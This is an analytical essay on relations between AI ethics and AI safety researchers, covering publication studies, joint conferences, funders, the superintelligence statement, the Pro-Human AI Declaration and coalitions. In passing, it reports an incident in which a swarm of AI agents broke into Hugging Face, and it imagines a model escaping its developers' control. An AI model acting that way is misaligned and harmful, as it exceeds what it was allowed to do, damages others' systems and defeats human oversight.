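Much of what Roytburg and Miller counted as AI safety has little to do with losing control of advanced AI. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) rechecked 4,317 of the papers they had classified, using a narrower definition of safety that covers the alignment, interpretation and security of highly capable systems. While 81.1 percent of the ethics papers kept their label, only 27.3 percent of the safety papers did. Most of the other safety papers were about the general reliability of AI models or ordinary machine learning.

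So the 83.1 percent measures the distance between AI ethics and a broad range of technical research. The smaller group that Tallinn and Coefficient mainly fund could be closer to AI ethics or further from it. The study also leaves out preprints and company reports, where much of that group's work appears.

A broad definition of AI safety can make the two camps appear to have more in common. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers found by November 2023, most of them peer-reviewed. The most common concern was how models cope with noisy data and unusual inputs, followed by the difficulty of monitoring what a model is doing. They argue that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition of making aircraft and medicines safe, and that people can contribute without believing in existential risk. This is a promising basis for cooperation, because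 a hospital needs a model that can handle unfamiliar patients whether or not its staff worry about extinction. But the search terms included "robust", a common word in machine learning, and the review left out online forums such as LessWrong, so the sample probably contained a lot of ordinary engineering.

Silva also found little published research on catastrophe. Of 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risks, while 761 were about interpretability. Ethics researchers could use many of these interpretability methods, as Leclerc's study of racial bias would.

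The two camps share methods, but safety papers still focus less on people. Silva found that 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. The safety share barely changed between 2020 and 2025, even though safety grew from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all papers at these conferences and overtook ethics. Some of this difference arises because Silva's definitions usually place research on social bias under ethics. Even so, the two camps have clearly missed opportunities to work together. Researchers have found in several papers that attempts to make language models less toxic, or to train them to follow human values, can harm speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, but almost all of the papers describe them as ethics problems.

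In their newer study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh placed 95.4 percent of 3,555 papers in a category they call "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the camps. But a paper with no reason to mention the other field, such as one about mislabelled images, gets the same low score. A more informative finding is that 40 percent of the safety papers and 25 percent of the ethics papers referred to the other field, usually in passing.

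They also found that the language of the two fields has become more similar over time, mainly because safety papers have become more like ethics papers. This is the best sign of convergence in any of these studies, but it is weak evidence because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound more alike.

### Joint venues

The two camps publish at many of the same conferences. Silva found that 97 percent of safety papers and 66 percent of ethics papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. But these events are so large that two people can easily present there for years without meeting. Safety researchers rarely publish at specialist ethics conferences. The three that Silva included published only 63 safety papers in six years.

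The most deliberate attempt at a shared venue is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which holds an annual conference for researchers, companies, nonprofits and governments. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appeared in its 2026 proceedings, praised the association but noted that its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks.

*Studying People to Study AI* combines a survey of 93 researchers with 17 interviews. Most of its participants came through IASEAI. One interviewee said of the 2026 conference that "the safety groups have money and presence" there, and another thought that the opportunities to bring the camps together "didn't quite work this year". These are two people's opinions, but their disappointment is worth noting because people who attend a joint conference are probably keener on joint work than most.

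None of these studies identifies who pays for IASEAI. If safety donors and public-interest foundations both fund it, it would be an unusually relevant shared grantee, because its purpose is to bring the camps together. If nearly all the money came from safety donors, that might explain the imbalance the interviewee saw. The joint meetings whose funders are known, such as the AI2050 fellows' annual gathering and Mozilla's 2024 convening, are much smaller.

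The survey also found that technical researchers worked across disciplines less often than those who study society or governance. Cost may be one reason. One interviewee had planned a $300,000 study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and couldn't carry it out. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Joint projects that use the ethics side's methods, such as interviews and fieldwork, will often be more expensive. A funder could make more of them possible by paying the extra cost, whether or not it cared about the divide between ethics and safety.

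Money isn't the only obstacle. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the questions that seemed important while making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis. Leclerc expects grant applicants to use a similar disguise, but this student was trying to satisfy an adviser who cared mostly about improving benchmark scores.

### How to test the effect of funding

Roytburg and Miller's study contains no data on funders. It combines all the years from 2020 to 2025, so it cannot show whether anything changed after 2023. It also lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest AI conferences, which supplied 43 percent of the papers Silva collected for that year. Those papers matter because research takes time to publish. Most papers from Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, which began in 2025, would have come out too late for the study.

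A better test could start with the acknowledgements in which researchers thank their funders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, for example, acknowledges a specific AI2050 grant for Kasirzadeh but not for Gyevnár. The two researchers obtained the full text of nearly all the 3,555 papers they studied, so someone could extract the funding information from those texts and check it against funders' grant lists. The test would then have four steps.

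1. Find researchers who received money from a funder that supports both camps, and record when each grant began.
2. Assign each researcher to a camp using only papers from before the grant. Otherwise, a safety researcher who started working on ethics because of the grant might count as mixed, which would hide the effect.
3. Match these researchers with others who had similar publications and co-authors but no such grant. Applicants who narrowly missed out would be best, so funders would need to share their shortlists.
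4. Compare how much each group's share of co-authors from the other camp changed.

Suppose the share rose from 10 to 16 percent among funded researchers and from 10 to 14 percent among the rest. The estimated effect of the grants is two percentage points, because the share among funded researchers would probably have risen by four points without them. Looking only at the funded group would give an estimate of six points.

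The comparison should also separate grants that require joint work from those that don't, because the hopeful and sceptical views of shared funding could each be right about one kind.

Selection bias would still be a problem for such a study. AI2050's nominators, for example, may favour people who already collaborate widely. Matching researchers on their earlier co-authors would help, but it wouldn't account for an interest in the other camp that hasn't yet led to a paper. Acknowledgements are also less useful for tracing general support, which may pay for an organisation's staff without being mentioned in any paper.

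The sample may also be too small. Many of AI2050's 127 fellows probably belong to neither camp. If only 60 could be placed in either camp and each had ten later co-authors, a rise of two percentage points in the share from the other camp would mean 12 more co-authors. One large joint paper could account for all 12, so a convincing study would have to combine the grants of several funders.

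## Whether hostility fell, and whether money was the reason

Research collaboration changes slowly, so better relations between AI ethics and AI safety might appear sooner in how the two camps treat each other in public. The signs would be joint letters or lawsuits, shared policy positions, fewer attacks, and organisations with staff or board members from both camps. Relations have improved somewhat since 2023, mainly because AI safety groups have taken up more of the ethics side's concerns and looked for political allies. But several of the best-known ethics organisations have not taken part, and shared funders seem to have contributed little to the change.

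Friendlier language doesn't always mean more agreement. Two groups can stop attacking each other and still want different laws, or support the same bill while despising each other's reasons.

The research described so far doesn't measure whether attitudes changed. The survey of 93 researchers took place only once, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied what researchers published, not what they thought of one another. The remaining evidence is public statements, mostly by organisations and well-known people, who may be friendlier or more hostile than the average researcher.

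### The tone in 2023 and since

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence warning about extinction. In 2026, it was supporting a campaign with broader concerns. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks people to call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", and the Center for AI Safety will deliver their signatures to lawmakers. The campaign still warns that AI could be the last thing that ever happens to humanity, but it also objects to scams, deepfakes, surveillance and artists having to compete with copies of themselves, which are familiar subjects in AI ethics.

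Omidyar Network has moved towards the safety side. In 2023 it put immediate risks ahead of existential ones. In 2026 three of its senior staff, including its then chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The declaration proposes prohibiting superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

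Others sound much as they did before. Mozilla still referred to "so-called existential risks" in 2025, and Gebru still argued in 2026 that general-purpose models could never be safe.

Safety groups have therefore changed more than ethics groups. They now campaign on many present harms, but the ethics side's leading research groups haven't started campaigning about loss of control. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found something similar in published papers, where safety research had moved towards the language of ethics more than ethics research had moved towards the language of safety.

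### The superintelligence statement

The largest joint letter of the period was the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, which had also organised the 2023 pause letter. The statement, launched on 22 October 2025 (Semafor, *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"*, 2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

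The second condition partly addresses an old complaint from Gebru, Bender and their co-authors, who had wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say in it. A test of scientific consensus alone would have left the decision to experts. But the statement doesn't specify how much public support would be enough or who would measure it. The list of dangers introducing the statement also goes beyond extinction, and starts with people losing their economic role and their freedoms.

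The Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The Future of Life Institute later listed 134,015 signatures. The institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry.

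The signatories' breadth is mostly political. The announcement names none of the four researchers who responded to the pause letter in 2023. The people it names who are closest to AI ethics are probably Daron Acemoğlu, an economist who studies AI's effects on workers, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI. The announcement concentrates on famous people, so other ethics researchers may well have signed. Still, Bannon and Rice signing the same statement doesn't show that AI ethics and AI safety researchers have reconciled.

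The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported that the statement exposed deep divisions over existential risk. Its example of a sceptic was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought existing language models were overrated. LeCun develops AI, so his scepticism is little evidence of whether ethics researchers had become less hostile.

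There is no sign that a funder of both AI ethics and AI safety was involved in the statement. It was organised by the Future of Life Institute, whose co-founders include the safety donor Jaan Tallinn (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). The progressive campaign group Ekō supplied 5,000 of the signatures through its own petition. This required the two groups to agree on a demand, but they did not need a common funder.

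### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute then tried to get a politically varied group to agree on much more. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an extract from The Verge posted by the Institute for Family Studies, describes about 90 people gathering in a New Orleans hotel without knowing who else was coming. They included church leaders, conservative academics and union representatives. The Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) dates the meeting to 26–28 January and credits the institute with writing the preamble to the resulting declaration. The institute published the declaration on 4 March, according to Hardin's *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (2026).

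The declaration has 33 principles in five groups. They cover much of what Gebru, Bender and their co-authors had accused the institute of neglecting three years earlier.

| What the critics wanted in 2023 | What the 2026 declaration includes |
|---|---|
| Systems for marking synthetic media | Clear labels on AI content that people could mistake for human work |
| Disclosure of training data | A right to see, correct and delete one's own personal data, but no general disclosure |
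| Companies accountable for their products | Legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for some executives |
| Attention to concentrated power | One of the five groups of principles |
| Attention to the exploitation of workers | Shared prosperity and democratic control over major changes to work, but nothing on working conditions |
| A say for the people most affected | Democratic decisions in general, with no special role for these people |

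This is a substantive change that goes well beyond politeness. But the declaration's 33 principles don't mention racial bias or discrimination, the subject of some of the best-known research in AI ethics. This is probably because conservative and progressive signatories would have disagreed about it. An ethics group founded to fight discrimination could agree with every principle and still find its main concern missing.

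Some people from the ethics side did sign, most notably Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now. She had argued in 2023 that the corporations controlling AI were a bigger danger than the technology itself. Signing was consistent with that view, because the declaration opposes AI monopolies and companies shaping the rules that govern them. David Autor, a labour economist with an AI2050 fellowship, and David Krueger, who is connected with Schmidt Sciences' safety programme, also signed. Schmidt supports both, but it supports so many researchers that the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

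The organisations that endorsed the declaration include unions, consumer advocates such as Public Citizen, and safety groups such as ControlAI and Encode. They also include a German network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, so the number of endorsements means little. AI Now, DAIR and Data & Society are not on the list.

All three have joined a different kind of coalition, and may prefer it. In July 2025 more than 90 labour, civil rights, environmental and consumer groups launched the People's AI Action Plan against the Trump administration's AI policy, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer groups launch 'People's AI Action Plan' to counter free-for-all development*. The list of signatories published by the AI Now Institute includes DAIR and Data & Society. It also includes the Economic Security Project and Demand Progress Education Fund, which later endorsed the Future of Life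 Institute's declaration, and Ekō, which gathers signatures for that declaration (Ekō, 2026). The last three groups can apparently work with either camp. As advocacy organisations rather than research institutes, they may find it easier to tolerate allies they partly disagree with.

The missing organisations may not have been at the meeting, or may seldom sign other groups' statements, so their absence doesn't necessarily mean they rejected the declaration. But Bannon's signature would be a good reason for an organisation that works on racial justice or migrants' rights not to sign. If that kept them away, the institute's search for conservative allies would have made an alliance with the ethics side harder.

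### Whether the signatures follow the money

If money from a shared funder encouraged groups to cooperate, the groups that Omidyar supports should have been drawn to the declaration, because Omidyar's senior staff signed it. Omidyar announced grants to five nonprofits in 2023. One of them, the AFL-CIO's technology institute, endorsed the declaration, and so did the Economic Security Project, the sister organisation of a second grantee. The other three, AI Now, Humane Intelligence and the Collective Intelligence Project, did not endorse it as organisations.

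Of the 12 organisations in the first round of grants from Humanity AI, which Omidyar co-chairs, only TechEquity endorsed the declaration. The grants came two months after the declaration, so they couldn't have caused the endorsement unless TechEquity signed late or expected the money.

The signatures on the declaration match the Future of Life Institute's own giving a little better. The institute funded Encode, and Fortune (2026) reports that the institute is also the largest single funder of Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. Both groups endorsed the declaration. But Pause AI took its name from the institute's 2023 letter and would surely have signed without a grant.

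Packard and Schmidt Sciences have the best records of funding work in both fields, but neither endorsed the declaration. This may only reflect caution, since foundations often avoid signing political statements. Still, the two funders most likely to have brought the camps together made no visible contribution to the period's broadest agreement on AI policy.

### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

Omidyar has a more direct role in the alliance that followed, the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty announced it on 15 September 2026 in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition's co-founders include Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Frank McCourt, who founded Project Liberty, which works on giving people more control over technology and their data. Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, had endorsed the March declaration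 as president of the Project Liberty Institute, but with the reservation that some of the principles on legal liability and competition would need more work.

According to the Pro-Human AI Coalition, its steering committee consists of Omidyar, the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Mila and a group called Ergo Impact. This is the best evidence so far of shared leadership, because a public-interest funder and one of the most prominent AI safety organisations now help run the same coalition, which involves more than signing the same letter.

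The coalition has five programmes: coordinating policy, designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair", working with countries other than the United States and China, developing campaign messages, and creating demand for better AI products. The design work will test whether its members agree. Many safety researchers oppose open release of the most capable models, so the coalition may eventually have to decide whether a system can be both safe and open.

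Its members include AI Safety Asia, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and an Oxford governance group that Tallinn's fund supported partly through its fairness track. Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League isn't on the list. As with the declaration, Omidyar is taking part but AI Now, which it has funded, is not.

It isn't clear who pays for the coalition. If Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute both do, it would be a stronger example of a shared grantee than the Safe AI Forum, because the two funders would also be setting its strategy together. But Omidyar's staff endorsed the declaration before the coalition existed, so at least in this case, any shared funding would be a result of cooperation that had already begun.

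### State laws and a common opponent

The camps have also defended the same laws. Groups from both camps opposed a budget bill provision that would have restricted states' regulation of AI, and the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision in July 2025. In December the Lawyers' Committee (2025) published a statement by leading civil rights organisations against a presidential order that, in their view, attempted to undermine state and local protections. In February 2026 the Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules.

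The camps can cooperate in this way without agreeing about which risks matter most. Suppose a state has one law against biased hiring software and another that makes developers of frontier models report dangerous incidents. A federal ban on state AI laws would remove both, so a civil rights group and a safety group have the same reason to oppose it. They can also oppose it separately. Civil rights organisations issued the December statement, and the Future of Life Institute has its own campaign. No shared funder appears to have coordinated them.

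The industry's political spending gives the AI ethics and AI safety camps another reason to cooperate. Leclerc describes Leading the Future, the committee that campaigns for lighter regulation, as backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and close to OpenAI's investors. He argues that the committee benefits whenever the two camps fight over whether bias or extinction is the real problem, because it can wait for them to exhaust each other.

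Leclerc also reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Encode in connection with its legal fight with Elon Musk. OpenAI wanted information about Encode's funding and its communications about SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI that was still under negotiation. Leclerc doesn't show that the subpoena changed anyone's relations, though a small nonprofit facing such a demand might reasonably look for allies, including ones it used to criticise. Encode had already worked with groups from both sides on SB 1047 in 2024.

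That earlier campaign is important because it had no confirmed shared funding. It also came before OpenAI's 2025 subpoena, so industry pressure in 2025 may have strengthened the cooperation but didn't start it.

The organisers' language since then supports the idea of a common opponent. The Pro-Human AI Coalition's slogan is "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition." Ekō's petition for the declaration attacks billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Campaigners may exaggerate an enemy to attract supporters, but they evidently think that opposition to a few powerful companies unites their allies.

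This explanation is weaker for ethics researchers who also see parts of the safety movement as an opponent. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates of both parties who favour AI regulation. To someone who distrusts every large AI company, the group's contest with Leading the Future might look like one part of the industry fighting another. Leclerc acknowledges that Gebru and others think the rules the safety side prefers protect the companies, because a developer that passes a safety test can use the result to defend itself while present harms continue.

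### Public concern and faster progress

Public opinion gives safety groups a separate reason to talk about present harms. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns, below job losses and damage to human relationships. The finding is more believable because it is inconvenient for Seismic's cause. A safety group that wants public support would benefit from campaigning on jobs and children, whatever it thinks of AI ethics researchers.

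People may rank extinction last and still support strict rules when asked about them. Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) surveyed 1,004 likely American voters in February. The institute reports that 69 percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe, and 72 percent thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. Respondents chose between opposing statements, so these figures may make loosely held opinions look firm.

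The institute has sometimes overstated what its polls show. With the October 2025 statement, it published a survey in which 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety, and only 5 percent supported the current, unregulated development of AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the other 95 percent must have included people who were unsure or wanted only modest rules.

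Even with that correction, public concern explains the changes in tone better than funding does. It explains why safety groups changed more than ethics groups, which were already talking about jobs, scams and children, and why the alliances are so politically broad. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that bipartisan anger at AI companies gave safety advocates a new opportunity. But a safety group can campaign against deepfakes without consulting anyone who has studied them, so public concern may lead the two camps to share complaints without cooperating much.

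Rapid progress in AI probably helped too. The most dramatic incident, when a swarm of agents broke into Hugging Face, happened in July 2026, after the superintelligence statement and the declaration, so it can't explain either. It might have encouraged some organisations to join the coalition that September.

AI progress has also changed which companies the two camps complain about. AI ethics researchers first studied systems such as facial recognition and welfare software, which often had little to do with the laboratories that worried AI safety researchers. Now the company whose chatbot might harm a teenager may also be training a model that its own staff can't fully control, so the two camps can want outside inspection of the same company for different reasons. Progress seems to me more likely to have had this effect than to have changed minds about extinction risk, since the main critics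 on the ethics side show little sign of changing theirs.

Foundations may also influence people in ways that don't appear in grant lists. Omidyar's staff know the unions and consumer groups, and their support could plausibly have reassured some of those groups that an alliance with the Future of Life Institute was respectable. That would be a real contribution, but it would come more from Omidyar's reputation and contacts than from its funding of both kinds of work.

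### Money as a source of suspicion

Funding can also make the camps trust each other less. In October 2026, Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reported that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would spend $10 million on news coverage of AI by the end of 2027. Editor and Publisher's article of the same title (2026) lists the first grants: $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, a video podcast from the American public broadcaster NPR, and $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers power and influence.

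Tani opens by describing Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement", and Tarbell's funding supports the description. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about $26 million in grants to the centre since 2022, 89 percent of it from Coefficient Giving and 8 percent from Tallinn. No public-interest foundation appears among the centre's main donors. However, the source is a database of AI safety grants, so it could easily miss money from elsewhere.

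Tani evidently expected readers to care who was paying, but that doesn't show that anyone in AI ethics objected. The grant for the power and influence desk might even produce reporting that ethics groups want, since the desk will examine how AI intersects with politics and money. But an ethics researcher who already believes that safety donors buy attention for distant risks will find it hard to judge the coverage on its merits. Even an accurate, important and independently edited story about a model escaping its developers' control could look to that researcher like something Coefficient had paid for.

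Ford funded the Pulitzer Center partly to draw attention away from hypothetical dangers, which invites the same suspicion from the other camp. If Ford and Coefficient jointly funded a newsroom and neither had any say over its stories, critics in either camp might find it harder to dismiss its reporting because of who paid for it.
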